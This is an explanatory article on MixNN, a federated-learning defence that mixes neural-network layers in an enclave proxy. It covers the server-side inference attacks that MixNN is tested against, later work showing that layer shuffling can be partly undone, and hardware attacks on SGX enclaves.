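# MixNN: Protecting Participants in Federated Learning by Mixing Neural-Network Layers

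## What is MixNN, and what can a server learn from model updates?

MixNN is a privacy defence for federated learning, in which many people or organisations train a shared machine-learning model while each keeps its own data. A proxy between the participants and the central server swaps neural-network layers among the participants' model updates. The server can still average the updates, but it cannot easily link a whole update to one participant.

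Thomas Lebrun, Antoine Boutet, Jan Aalmoes and Adrien Baud, of INSA Lyon and the French research institute Inria, proposed MixNN. They described it in a September 2021 preprint, *MIXNN* by Boutet, Aalmoes and colleagues (2021), and presented a later version at the Middleware conference in Quebec City in November 2022, listed in the computer-science bibliography dblp under *23rd Middleware 2022* (2022). Both versions use the same mechanism, but their evaluations differ. The preprint tests MixNN only against attribute inference, in which the server deduces a trait such as gender, and compares it only with adding random noise to what participants send. According to its abstract, the conference version, *MixNN*, adds membership inference (deducing whether a given record was part of the training data) and a comparison with model compression. Lecture slides by Frindel and Boutet (2023), *Privacy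 in machine learning*, identify the compression method as pruning, which removes parameters from a network, and list a further measure, "updates linkability", which is how well the server can link participants to what they sent.

Sonia Ben Mokhtar did not co-write either version. She co-wrote a paper on a different defence in the same 2022 proceedings, *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone*, which protects sensitive layers in secure hardware on the participant's device. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022) also used the name *MixNN*, for an unrelated system that spreads one model's layers over many servers to keep the model itself secret.

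### A round of federated learning

Federated learning suits data that people would rather not pool. The participants may be individual devices or whole institutions. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) mentions phone keyboards that learn from what their users type, and hospitals that jointly build a model of patient survival.

Training runs in rounds. The server sends each participant a copy of the shared model. Each participant trains its copy on its own data, which changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The participant keeps its raw data and returns an update, which is either the new parameters or the difference between the new and old ones. The server averages the updates into a new shared model and sends that out to begin the next round.

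Athanasiou, Jung and Palamidessi (2026), in *Protection Against Source Inference Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the best-known averaging rule, FedAvg, as

W = Σᵢ (Nᵢ / N) wᵢ

where wᵢ is the model that participant i returns, Nᵢ is the number of records it holds and N is the total number of records. Suppose three participants hold 100, 100 and 200 records and return the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for some parameter. FedAvg gives (100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.45. The MixNN preprint uses a plain mean instead, in which every participant counts equally, and the result is 0.4.

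The models here are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer uses its own parameters to transform the previous layer's output, then passes on the result. For an input X and layers F₁ to Fₙ, the network's output is Fₙ(…F₂(F₁(X))…). In a fully connected layer, every unit receives the whole output of the previous layer, while in a convolutional layer, each unit receives only a small region of it. Boutet and colleagues used a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers for three of their four datasets. An update to this network therefore consists of five blocks of numbers, one per layer, and the proxy mixes these blocks.

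### Why an update reflects the data behind it

Participants usually train by stochastic gradient descent. The algorithm takes a small batch b of the participant's records, measures the model's error on them (the loss L), and moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces that error:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(b; θ)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, ∇L is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The participant's records enter the formula through b. Two participants who start from the same model but hold different records will move it in different directions, and each participant's update is the sum of the steps that participant takes.

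Model updates can reflect more than the task a network is being trained for. Melis and colleagues found that deep networks form internal representations of all kinds of features, some of them irrelevant to the task. For example, a network that learns to tell men from women in photographs may also learn to represent glasses. Some attacks recover the training data itself. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a British government post, reproduces results in which researchers reconstructed nearly perfect approximations of training examples from the updates to four different models.

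In Melis and colleagues' experiments, the attacker was another participant. When there were more than two participants, the attacker saw only the others' combined updates, and on image tasks the attack weakened once there were more than about a dozen participants. They also note that an attacker who sees only combined models may learn something about the training data without being able to trace it to a particular participant. The server in ordinary federated learning is in a much stronger position to attack, because it receives each update separately and knows who sent it. MixNN is meant to remove that advantage while still giving the server the average it needs.

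### Four kinds of inference

In **membership inference**, the attacker already has a record and works out whether it was part of the training data. Melis and colleagues did this with location profiles from the Foursquare check-in service and a model that predicted users' gender. Their attack flagged every profile in the training data, and 99% of its flags were correct. Membership alone can be damaging. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a certain disease, anyone whose record was in the training data probably has it.

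In the MixNN preprint, **property inference** means working out the features that characterise a whole class the model recognises. If one class in a face-recognition model is Bob, an attacker might learn that Bob wears glasses. Melis and colleagues doubt that a good classifier could or should avoid revealing such features, since it has to use Bob's appearance to recognise him.

In **attribute inference**, the attacker deduces a trait that the model was not meant to learn. For example, a model might use data from a phone's motion sensors to distinguish walking from sitting or climbing stairs, and the server might deduce a participant's gender from their update to that model. Attribute inference is the leak that MixNN was tested against in the preprint.

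Papers differ in how they use the terms "property inference" and "attribute inference". Melis and colleagues, and later Chen, Xu and colleagues in *Where Does This Data Come From?* (2025), also use "property inference" for traits the model was not meant to learn. If a model is trained to classify gender, they would call wearing glasses a property, while MixNN would call it an attribute. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) uses "attribute inference" for attacks on specific features of participants' data, which is close to MixNN's usage.

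In **source inference**, the attacker knows that a record was part of the training data and deduces which participant holds it. Athanasiou and colleagues give the example of several hospitals, including a cancer hospital, that train a model together. If the server traces a patient's record to the cancer hospital, it can infer that the patient probably has cancer.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Source Inference Attacks*, showed that the server needs only the record and each participant's returned model to do this. It runs the record through each model and picks the participant whose model has the smallest loss, because that model was probably trained on the record. The attack identified the right participant up to 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. It works best when participants' models overfit (fit their own training records too closely), which Hu and colleagues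 attribute mainly to differences between the participants' data. The MixNN preprint does not discuss source inference, but the attack is directly relevant to MixNN's design because it requires complete models that can each be linked to a participant.

### Whom MixNN trusts

Boutet and colleagues assume that each participant's device, data and local training can be trusted. They do not consider participants who send bad updates to spoil the shared model or plant hidden behaviour in it.

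MixNN's design treats the machine that runs the proxy as untrusted, so the proxy works inside an enclave, a hardware-protected area of the processor (Intel SGX) meant to hide code and data from the machine's operator. Participants encrypt their updates so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The operator is assumed to be unable to read the updates or alter the mixing, but can still observe the machine's network traffic, power consumption and memory access patterns. Participants' privacy depends heavily on the enclave, because the proxy holds every participant's complete update in readable form before mixing.

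The adversary is the server, which may be curious or malicious. A curious server follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn what it can from the updates it receives. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), most deployed federated systems assume a curious server. A malicious server breaks the protocol by altering the model it sends out so that the updates it gets back reveal more. In the threat model of *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024), the attacker can choose one participant and send it altered models in selected rounds.

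Researchers disagree about how seriously to take a malicious server. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* excludes it, partly because earlier work had shown that participants can detect a server's tampering by inspecting the model or the gradients. Chen and colleagues consider it realistic and built a source-inference attack around it. Their server deliberately makes the shared model worse at predicting the target record, then sends it out. The participant who holds the record trains the model back to a good prediction, the others mostly do not, and the difference exposes the holder. MixNN's threat model includes servers that tamper with the model as well as those that do not, and assumes that participants do not try to detect tampering. That is a demanding test for a defence, at least in what it lets the server do.

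### How ∇Sim works

Boutet and colleagues designed an attribute-inference attack, ∇Sim (∇ is the usual symbol for a gradient), to measure how much information updates leak about participants. The attack uses the direction of a participant's update to infer an attribute such as gender. If women's data tend to move the model in one direction and men's data in another, the direction of an update is evidence of the participant's gender.

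The server first needs auxiliary data, which are records similar to the participants' own and already labelled with the sensitive trait. It might collect these itself or take them from a public dataset. It then trains one reference model for each value of the trait, such as one only on women's data and one only on men's. Each reference model has the same architecture as the shared model.

Next the server turns models into directions. Call the model it sent out θ, the model that a participant returned θ′, and the reference model for class k φₖ. The participant's update is g = θ′ − θ, and the reference direction rₖ = φₖ − θ is the move that would have led from the shared model to that reference model. The server compares the two by cosine similarity:

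cos(g, rₖ) = (g · rₖ) / (‖g‖ ‖rₖ‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists of numbers, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their magnitudes. The score is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server assigns the participant to the class with the highest score.

An invented model with two parameters shows the arithmetic. The server sends out θ = (0, 0), and the reference models are (3, 4) for women and (12, 5) for men. A participant returns (1, 1), so g = (1, 1), with length √2 ≈ 1.414.

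- Women: (1 × 3 + 1 × 4) / (1.414 × 5) ≈ 0.99
- Men: (1 × 12 + 1 × 5) / (1.414 × 13) ≈ 0.92

The server guesses that the participant is a woman. If she had trained for longer and returned (2, 2), the scores would have been the same, because they depend only on direction.

This is the passive form of the attack, which a curious server can carry out without the participant noticing. The server can also repeat it over several rounds, which strengthens the fingerprint by making the influence of the participant's data easier to see. But the margin in the example is small, and it might also be small in practice because both reference models have learned the same main task, so the two reference directions have much in common.

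In the active form, the server sends out a model that is equidistant from the reference models instead of the real shared model. With two classes, the simplest choice is the midpoint, which in the example is (7.5, 4.5). From there, the women's reference model lies in the direction (−4.5, −0.5) and the men's in the exact opposite direction, (4.5, 0.5), so whatever the two directions had in common has cancelled out. If the same participant now moves the model by (−2, 1), her scores are about 0.84 for women and −0.84 for men, whereas before they differed by only 0.07. The drawbacks are that the server has to break the protocol and that participants spend the round training from a model that is not the average of their earlier work.

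Both forms depend on good auxiliary data, and the paper's main experiments favored the attacker. The server had four-fifths of the users in each dataset as background knowledge and reference models trained for five rounds. A real server might have much less data, or data from people who differ from its participants in ways that make the reference directions less distinct. ∇Sim also assumes that all the layers of an update came from the same participant, an assumption that mixing is designed to break.

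## How does MixNN mix layers, and what did its authors' tests show?

MixNN's proxy changes only what participants send. They receive the shared model unaltered, and the server needs no new software because each message it receives has the same format as an ordinary update. Participants direct the learning application's traffic to the proxy, much as they would set a web proxy in a browser. Boutet and colleagues wanted an individual or a non-profit organisation to be able to run the proxy without the server operator's cooperation, since an operator who hopes to learn about participants has no reason to help protect them.

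### From participant to server

The preprint describes the procedure as follows.

1. The enclave generates a pair of keys and gives participants the public one. Participants can also ask for attestation, a hardware-backed proof that the enclave is genuine and runs the intended code.
2. A participant trains the model, encrypts the update with the public key and sends it to the proxy.
3. The enclave decrypts the update and splits it by layer. It keeps one list per layer, so a five-layer network needs five lists. Each list has room for k entries, a number that stays fixed from the moment the enclave starts.
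4. The first k updates fill the lists, and the proxy forwards nothing.
5. When another update arrives, the proxy removes one random entry from each list, joins these layers into a complete update and forwards it to the server. The layers of the new arrival take the empty places.

The idea comes from mix networks, which David Chaum proposed in 1981 for untraceable e-mail. A mix is a machine that collects messages from many senders and shuffles them before sending them on, so that someone watching the traffic cannot match incoming messages to outgoing ones. A mix network passes each message through several such machines. MixNN instead uses a single proxy and relies on the enclave to make that proxy trustworthy.

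MixNN also splits up each update, which a mail system cannot do with its messages. MixNN can do this because the server only needs the average of the updates. If the proxy only shuffled whole updates, the server would not know who sent each one, but each would still contain one person's complete identifying pattern.

### Why the average stays the same

Averaging treats each parameter separately, so when the server averages layer 1, it makes no difference which layer 2 arrived in the same message.

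Suppose that participants A, B and C train a model with two layers and, to keep the arithmetic short, one parameter in each layer.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A sends | 1 | 3 |
| B sends | 2 | 0 |
| C sends | 6 | 3 |
| **Average without MixNN** | **3** | **2** |
| First forwarded update | 2 (from B) | 3 (from C) |
| Second forwarded update | 6 (from C) | 3 (from A) |
| Third forwarded update | 1 (from A) | 0 (from B) |
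| **Average with MixNN** | **3** | **2** |

The second forwarded update happens to equal C's original because A and C have the same value in layer 2. Real layers hold so many numbers that two participants would almost never send identical layers.

The general proof in the preprint is the same argument with more symbols. Let C now stand for the number of participants and L for the number of updates that the proxy forwards. Write M(i, j) for the participant whose layer j goes into forwarded update i, and θ(j, c) for layer j of participant c. For layer j, the server computes

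(1/L) Σᵢ θ(j, M(i, j))

where i runs from 1 to L. Without MixNN it would compute

(1/C) Σ_c θ(j, c)

If L = C and the proxy sends each participant's layer j exactly once, the two sums contain the same terms in a different order, so they are equal. This holds for every layer, so the new shared model is the same with or without the proxy.

Boutet and colleagues also require that M never put two layers from the same participant in one forwarded update. This rule is meant to protect privacy, and the average does not depend on it. It can hold only if there are at least as many participants as layers, and random draws do not guarantee it. With 16 participants and five layers, the chance that five independent draws pick five different participants is (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / 16⁵, or about 0.50. The implementation seems to draw from each list independently. If so, about half of the updates the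 proxy forwards would contain two or more layers from the same participant.

The reordering argument also works for other rules that treat every parameter separately and ignore the order of the values, such as taking the median. It fails when the server needs whole updates. Some federated systems group participants with similar updates and train a separate model for each group, which helps when people's data differ a lot. A server behind MixNN could not do this because the updates it receives no longer correspond to individual participants.

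### When the average does change

The proof assumes a plain mean, whereas FedAvg weights participants by their number of records. Suppose A, B and C hold 10, 10 and 80 records. The correct weighted average for layer 1 is

(10 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 80 × 6) / 100 = 5.1

If the proxy reorders the layer-1 values to 6, 2, 1 and the server goes on applying the weights 10, 10, 80 in the old order, the result is

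(10 × 6 + 10 × 2 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.6

Attaching each weight to its layer restores the average, because C's 6 still counts 80 times wherever it ends up. But it also weakens the protection, because the server could tell that two layers with the weight 80 both came from C and put C's update back together from the weights alone.

If the proxy instead multiplied each layer by its weight before mixing, and participants sent parameters, the server could infer the weight from the layer's size. All participants start the round from the same model, so C's weighted layers would be roughly eight times as large as A's. Equal weights avoid this problem but give a participant with 10 records as much influence as one with 80.

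Another difficulty is that L = C requires the proxy to wait for everyone's update and then forward everything, whereas the implementation described in the preprint always keeps k updates back. With the same three participants and k = 2, the updates from A and B fill the lists. When C's update arrives, the proxy forwards one layer-1 value, either A's 1 or B's 2, and the server uses that as the average instead of 3. C's value of 6 cannot leave the proxy until another update arrives, which will not happen before the next round.

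With larger lists, some layers would stay in the lists for a long time. If k = 16 and 20 participants report in each round, a layer has a 1 in 16 chance of leaving at each arrival, so the chance that it stays for a whole round is (15/16)²⁰, or about 0.28. The server would then average fresh layers with layers that participants had trained from an older shared model. If k were as large as the number of participants, the server would receive nothing in the first round, and training would stall.

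The proof would hold for a proxy that emptied its lists at the end of every round. If some participants dropped out, the server would still get the correct plain mean of the rest, though from a smaller mix. Boutet and colleagues probably had something like this proxy in mind, since their proof has the proxy wait for all C participants. The preprint gives no value for k in its accuracy tests. In the abstract of the conference version, Boutet and colleagues repeat that mixing does not affect the result of the aggregation, which can be true only if everything that enters the proxy in a round also leaves it in that round.

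### How the preprint tested privacy

The preprint's tests used four datasets. MotionSense and MobiAct contain motion-sensor recordings from phones carried in a front pocket, by 24 people in MotionSense and 58 in MobiAct. The shared model learned to recognise six activities, such as jogging and climbing stairs, and the attacker tried to deduce each person's gender. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. The model learned to detect smiles in these photographs, and the attacker again tried to deduce gender.

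CIFAR10 consists of 60,000 small images of things such as airplanes, cats and dogs. It has no participants, so the researchers invented 20 and divided them into groups of six, six and eight. They gave each group its own preferred classes of image, which didn't overlap with those of other groups, and drew 80% of each participant's images from those classes. The attacker had to deduce each participant's group. Group membership is unusually easy to detect because it is almost the same as the labels that the model is learning to predict.

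Training lasted between 10 and 30 rounds, and participants went through their own data two or three times per round. The attack was the active form of ∇Sim, with reference models built on data from four-fifths of the users. The preprint reports these scores for how often the attack named the right trait:

| Dataset | Participants per round | No protection | With MixNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 16 | 100% | 33% |
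| MotionSense | 20 | about 80% | about 50% |
| MobiAct | 40 | about 94% | about 50% |
| LFW | 20 | about 66% | about 50% |

The unprotected scores are from the fourth round for CIFAR10 and the fifth for the other datasets. With MixNN, the attack did no better than random guessing among three groups or between two genders.

The drop is large for the first three datasets. LFW is harder to interpret because the preprint does not give the proportion of men and women among the participants. If 66% were of one gender, an attacker who always guessed that gender would score 66% without looking at any update. This is also a minor concern for CIFAR10, where always guessing the largest group would be right 40% of the time.

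The meaning of the scores also depends on which people they cover. In CIFAR10, 16 of the 20 participants trained in each round, and four-fifths of the 20, also 16, supplied background data, so at least 12 people did both. If the scores include those people, MixNN withstood an attack that had a considerable advantage, because the attack's reference models had already learned from the data behind the updates. The scores may instead cover only the remaining fifth of the users, which the preprint sets aside as a test set. Each run on CIFAR10 or MotionSense would then have judged only four or five people, and one wrong guess would have moved the result by 20 points or more. Averaging over five repetitions makes this less serious, but the percentages are still rough.

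A separate experiment varied the amount of background data the server used to build its reference models. With ordinary federated learning, the attack improved with more data, and it improved in the same way when participants added noise. With MixNN, extra data made little difference. This fits how MixNN works, because knowing more exactly how a woman's update differs from a man's is of little use to the server when the update it examines contains layers from both.

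All these scores come from tests in which the server treats each mixed update as if it came from one participant. A server that knows about the mixing might first try to sort the layers back into their original sets. The preprint examines this possibility only by testing how similar participants' updates are.

### Comparison with added noise

The preprint compares MixNN with a scheme in which participants protect themselves by adding a random number to every parameter of their updates. The numbers came from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Boutet and colleagues modelled this scheme on local differential privacy, though adding noise does not by itself guarantee it.

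The model's accuracy on its main task was the same with MixNN as with ordinary federated learning on all four datasets, as the proof implies for a plain mean. Noise lowered accuracy by 10% on average and slowed training. At the sixth round, participants' accuracy averaged 0.68 with MixNN and 0.56 with noise. On every dataset, most participants had a less accurate model with noise than with MixNN.

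Noise also protected privacy less well than MixNN. The preprint reports that the attack was "around 65%" more accurate against noisy updates than against MixNN, averaged over the datasets. The attack's four scores against MixNN average about 46%, so this must be a relative increase, because adding 65 percentage points would exceed 100%. The attack was therefore probably right about three-quarters of the time against noisy updates, compared with 85% without protection.

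The noise did a lot of damage to the model but little to the attack. Averaging over 16 participants reduces the noise in each parameter to a standard deviation of 1/√16, or 0.25, which is still enough to disturb a network. The attack, ∇Sim, compares directions over all the parameters at once. Random numbers with no preferred direction pull every similarity score towards zero, but they can do so without changing which score is highest.

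The preprint compares MixNN with only one amount of noise. Less noise would have preserved more accuracy but hidden less, and more noise would have done the opposite. MixNN beat this one setting in both accuracy and privacy, but the results don't show how the best-tuned noise would have performed.

### Time and memory

Boutet and colleagues measured the proxy's overhead by running it in an SGX enclave with the five-layer CIFAR10 network. Each update used 26.9 MB and took 0.19 seconds to process, with 0.17 for decryption and 0.02 for storage. Mixing added 0.03 seconds on average. A round of 16 participants would therefore take about three and a half seconds, if the mixing time applies to each update. With one more convolutional layer in the network, each update used 51.3 MB and took 0.22 seconds to process.

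These delays hardly matter in a system whose phones train only while charging and on Wi-Fi. Waiting for enough updates to mix will usually take much longer than mixing them, but a server that collects everyone's update before averaging has to wait anyway.

Memory is the tighter limit. According to the preprint, applications can use only 96 MB of the 128 MB that the processor reserves for enclaves. That is enough for three CIFAR10 updates, or one update from the slightly larger network, but the 16 updates in a CIFAR10 round need about 430 MB.

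Boutet and colleagues accept that the data may not fit in the enclave and propose storing the excess outside it in encrypted form. The machine's operator could then watch which pieces the proxy fetches, so they suggest adding oblivious RAM, a technique that disguises the pattern of memory accesses. They call its overhead negligible because updates arrive only occasionally. But they also warn that moving data in and out of an enclave is slow, and they report no timings with oblivious RAM. The 0.19 seconds covers only decrypting an update and storing it in the enclave's own memory, so a proxy handling a full round with outside storage would be slower, though the preprint doesn't show by how much.

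### What the conference version added

According to the conference version's abstract, which gives no scores, MixNN "significantly limits both the membership and attribute inferences" compared with model compression and noise, and keeps the accuracy of ordinary federated learning.

In their 2023 slides on the conference paper, Frindel and Boutet list the same four datasets as the preprint. They report that MixNN keeps the server from linking participants to their updates, that its protection is "hard to break" and that the proxy can handle a large number of users. The text of the slides gives no figures for these findings either, so it gives little idea of how large the gain over compression was or how many users the proxy could handle.

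The equal-average proof limits what the membership result can mean. Mixing can make it harder to tell from an individual update whether a certain record was in that participant's data. It cannot hide anything that the averaged model reveals, since that model is the same with or without MixNN. For example, if a server can run a membership test on a hospital network's shared model and learn that a patient's record was in the training data, it can do so whether or not a proxy mixed the layers first.

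## Can the server work out which layers came from whom?

To undo the mixing, a server could try different combinations of layers until it rebuilt a participant's original update. Boutet and colleagues argued that the layers would be too similar to sort by participant. For each participant, they counted how many others had sent an update within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of that participant's own (the straight-line distance between two updates, treating each as a point with one coordinate per parameter). On all four datasets, every participant had at least a few such neighbours.

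This evidence is indirect because the test involved no attempt to sort the layers. A distance of 0.5 means little without the typical size of an update, which the preprint does not give. If updates had a length of 0.3, two updates at right angles would be 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.42 apart and would count as neighbours, although their cosine similarity would be 0 and ∇Sim could easily tell them apart. ∇Sim also scored perfectly on unprotected CIFAR10 updates, so having close neighbours did not stop an update from being informative.

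The count also compares whole updates, but a server behind MixNN has to match single layers, and two updates that are close overall can differ clearly in one layer. The server may not even need to distinguish between participants with similar updates. If it confuses one woman's layers with another's, it can still infer that both are women.

### Trying one layer at a time

Athanasiou and colleagues ran the most direct test so far. They cite the MixNN paper for the idea of shuffling layers but tested their own shuffler, not MixNN's proxy. In their test, a curious server attempts source inference. This attack needs participants' individual models, so the server must first undo the shuffling.

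The server tries to identify the target's layers using a small sample of data that resembles the target's training data but does not overlap with it. For example, a pharmaceutical company might know some of the patients that a hospital has treated. If the shuffler permutes whole models, the server runs the sample through each model and picks the most accurate one, because a model usually does best on data similar to its training data.

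Mixed layers seem to make this much harder. With 16 participants and five layers, as in MixNN's CIFAR10 tests, any of the 16 first layers could belong with any of the 16 second layers, and so on, which gives 16⁵ = 1,048,576 combinations. The attack avoids trying them all:

1. The server averages every layer except the last over all participants.
2. It attaches one participant's final layer to the averaged layers and measures how accurate the resulting model is on the sample.
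3. It repeats this with each of the other final layers and assigns the most accurate one to the target.

This takes 16 trials. Only the final layer of the rebuilt model comes from the target, but Athanasiou and colleagues expected that layer to matter most because it tends to contribute more to overfitting.

A similar shortcut works when the shuffler permutes every parameter separately. The server starts from the average model and goes through the final layer one parameter at a time, keeping whichever participant's value gives the best accuracy on the sample. The final layer of the paper's CIFAR-10 network has 1,290 parameters, so with ten participants the attack needs 12,900 trials.

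### How often the attack succeeded

The main experiments had ten participants, so random guessing would pick the right one 10% of the time. They used three image datasets, which were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). The networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had two convolutional and three fully connected layers, like MixNN's, while the CIFAR-100 network was ResNet-18, which is much deeper. The server's sample was 5% as large as the target's training data.

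The experiments varied α from 0.1 to 1 to control how much participants' data differed. A few participants hold most of the images in each class at 0.1, and the shares are more even at 1. The table gives the success rates for CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1 and for an additional test on synthetic tabular data.

| What the shuffler permutes | CIFAR-10 | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 46% |
| Whole models | 45% | 39% |
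| Layers | 42% | 37% |
| Single parameters | 27% | 21% |

Shuffling layers lowered the success rate by only two or three percentage points compared with shuffling whole models. The gap on MNIST was also small. It was larger on CIFAR-100, where at α = 0.1 the attack succeeded about 78% of the time against whole models and 60% against layers. Athanasiou and colleagues suggest that a network as complex as ResNet-18 may also overfit in its earlier layers, which the attack ignores. Mixing layers may therefore protect deeper networks more against this attack, but a success rate of 60% is still six times that of guessing.

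### What the attack depends on

The attack weakens as α rises and participants' data become more similar. It also does worse with a smaller or altered sample of the target's data. On CIFAR-10, success against shuffled layers fell from 42% to 20% when the sample shrank to 0.5% of the target's data, to 25% when the sample images were turned upside down, and to 16% when their colours were strongly changed. All of these results are still better than guessing.

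Source inference is also harder with more participants. Without any shuffling, its success on CIFAR-10 fell from 51% with 10 participants to 16% with 50, but it went back up to 50% when only 10 of the 50 took part in each round. Success therefore depends on how many participants report together, not how many have signed up. MixNN's own tests had 16 to 40 participants per round, which falls between these cases.

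The need for prior knowledge probably matters most in practice. A company might well hold data on some of a hospital's patients, but a server is less likely to have a sample of the data on one person's phone. A server with a sample already knows something about the target. If the sample shows that a hospital mostly treats cancer, the server could guess where a cancer patient's record came from without looking at any updates. The 10% baseline ignores this, so the results may overstate how much such a server learns from the updates.

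Source inference is also a different problem from the attribute inference that the MixNN preprint tested, so these results don't show how often a server could deduce someone's gender from mixed layers. But they do undermine the argument that layers are too alike to sort, since a single layer often held enough information to match it to its owner.

### Shuffling bits instead of layers

As a remedy, Athanasiou and colleagues propose splitting each parameter into bits before shuffling. In their example, two participants hold the values 0.34 and 0.21. The participants multiply these by 100 to get 34 and 21, then take the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7, which are (1, 4, 6) for 34 and (0, 1, 0) for 21. Each participant writes each remainder as a row of ones followed by zeros. For the divisor 5, a remainder of 4 becomes 11110 and 1 becomes 10000.

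The shuffler mixes these ten bits, so the server can count five ones but can't tell how many came from each participant. Its counts for the three divisors are 1, 5 and 6, which leave remainders of 1, 0 and 6. The only number from 0 to 104 with those remainders is 55, so the two values sum to 0.55 and average 0.275.

Athanasiou and colleagues prove that the scrambled bits carry no more information than their sum. The server therefore has no individual models to compare, and in the experiments the success rate of source inference fell to 10%, the same as guessing. The defence makes messages larger and loses a little precision. With five decimal digits per parameter, participants sent 1.81 times as much data as usual, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about 53% instead of 55%. The server also has to decode the messages, so the defence needs the cooperation of the server's operator. MixNN was designed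 to work without that cooperation.

### Following participants from round to round

*Fingerprint Attack* (Xu, Cohn and Ohrimenko, 2023) had already shown a weakness in shuffling. It studied a shuffler that removes names from whole updates and permutes them. The server had no sample of anyone's data. It matched the updates from each round with those from the next by choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity.

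In one test, 20 participants trained a small language model, each using newsgroup posts on a single topic. Over ten rounds, the attack grouped every update correctly. It did less well with 70 participants who each had one speaker's utterances from a collection of dialogues. Its purity, the share of updates that belong to the participant with the most updates in their group, was 0.50, compared with 0.15 for random grouping.

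The perfect result did not require whole updates. The main experiments used gradients from only the first of the model's four Transformer layers, and either of two linear layers inside it was enough by itself. A linear layer computes y = Wx + b, where x is its input and W its weights. The gradient of the loss L with respect to those weights is

∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y) xᵀ

The input x is a factor in this gradient, so a participant whose texts keep producing similar inputs will tend to produce similar gradients in every round.

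MixNN moves each layer as a block, so it leaves this pattern intact. A server could presumably link the first layers it receives from round to round, then do the same for the second layers and so on, though Xu and colleagues did not test MixNN. The server would then have a separate chain for each layer and would still have to work out which chains belong to the same person. Attendance might help, because if someone takes part only in rounds 2, 5 and 9, all of that person's chains should have entries in just those rounds. But irregular attendance also makes the chains harder to build, since the pairing method assumes that the same people take part every time. Layers that wait in the proxy's lists would blur the pattern further.

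The newsgroup experiment also favoured the attacker because the shared model changed very slowly. When the server's learning rate was 100 times higher, purity fell from 1.00 to 0.53. Adding noise to the gradients at one moderate setting reduced purity to 0.22, about the same as random grouping, though training took roughly three times as many steps to converge.

### When participants receive different models

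The attacks described so far work even if the server sends everyone the same model. MixNN's threat model also includes a malicious server that sends each participant a different model, and mixing is poorly suited to defending against this.

Mixing hides which participant a layer came from only if every participant started with the same model. Local training usually changes a model in small steps, so a returned layer still resembles the one the participant received. If the server sends participants different enough layers, it can match each returned layer to the one it sent and identify the participant, even after mixing. The preprint's tests of the active form of ∇Sim seem to have used one altered model for all participants, so they don't cover this case.

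A server that sends participants customised models can recover their training data as well as learn who sent what. *LOKI* (Zhao, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack in which the server gives each participant different convolutional parameters, chosen so that each person's contribution remains separate even when the server sees only the sum of all updates. In a test with 100 participants who each had 64 CIFAR-100 images, the attack recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 images in a single round and identified whose they were. Mixing leaves the sum unchanged, so it should not stop this attack.

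As a countermeasure, the proxy or the participants could compare short digital fingerprints of the models to check that everyone has received the same one. The MixNN preprint includes no such check.

### Does finer shuffling make recombination infeasible?

Riya, Kotevska and Sun are more optimistic about shuffling in *IntraShuffler* (June 2026), which combines it with noise. In their system, participants add noise to their updates before sending them. The shuffler groups participants with the same or similar privacy settings, then permutes each parameter separately within each group.

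If n participants each send d parameters, there are nᵈ ways to assemble one update. With four participants and 10,000 parameters, that is 4¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰²¹. The MixNN paper concludes that no server could search through so many combinations.

That is true of an exhaustive search, but the attack by Athanasiou and colleagues does not search exhaustively. Choosing the best value for one parameter at a time would take 4 × 10,000 = 40,000 trials. Riya and colleagues argue more convincingly that the server needs some way to recognise a correct combination. Without a sample of the target's data, it has no obvious way to do this, and noise should make even a good sample less useful. This seems plausible, but they support it with the count of combinations rather than by running the earlier attack against their system.

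Riya and colleagues' comparison of shuffling whole layers with shuffling single parameters is less encouraging for MixNN. On electricity data from London households, a server tried to infer the kind of data behind the noisy updates, using older data from a similar source rather than a sample from the target. Its accuracy was 0.62 when the shuffler permuted whole layers and 0.28 when it permuted single parameters. They explain that shuffling whole layers preserves the relationships between parameters within each layer, which the fingerprinting attack also relies on.

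MixNN protects participants less when few of them share a group, and its protection depends on the shuffler being honest and not colluding with the server.

### Can the enclave keep the proxy's secrets?

All these attacks assume that the attacker sees only shuffled data. An operator who could read the data inside MixNN's proxy would see each participant's layers before they were shuffled, and so wouldn't need to work out which layers came from whom.

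Boutet and colleagues knew that enclaves can leak information through side channels, indirect clues such as timing or patterns of memory use. Their proxy takes the same time to process every update for a given model, so timing should reveal little, and oblivious RAM would hide the pattern of memory accesses. But they still assume that the operator can't read the proxy's data.

Research since 2025 has weakened that assumption. SGX encrypts an enclave's data when it leaves the processor for main memory, as *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) explains. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), current processors encrypt deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext while the key is unchanged. Someone who taps the connection to the memory can build a dictionary of known ciphertexts and use it to recognise secret values without learning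 the encryption key.

In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported on WireTap, an attack that uses a device placed between the processor and the memory. The researchers extracted a secret attestation key from a machine that still had fully trusted status. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended the approach to newer DDR5 memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They also extracted a private key directly from an application's enclave.

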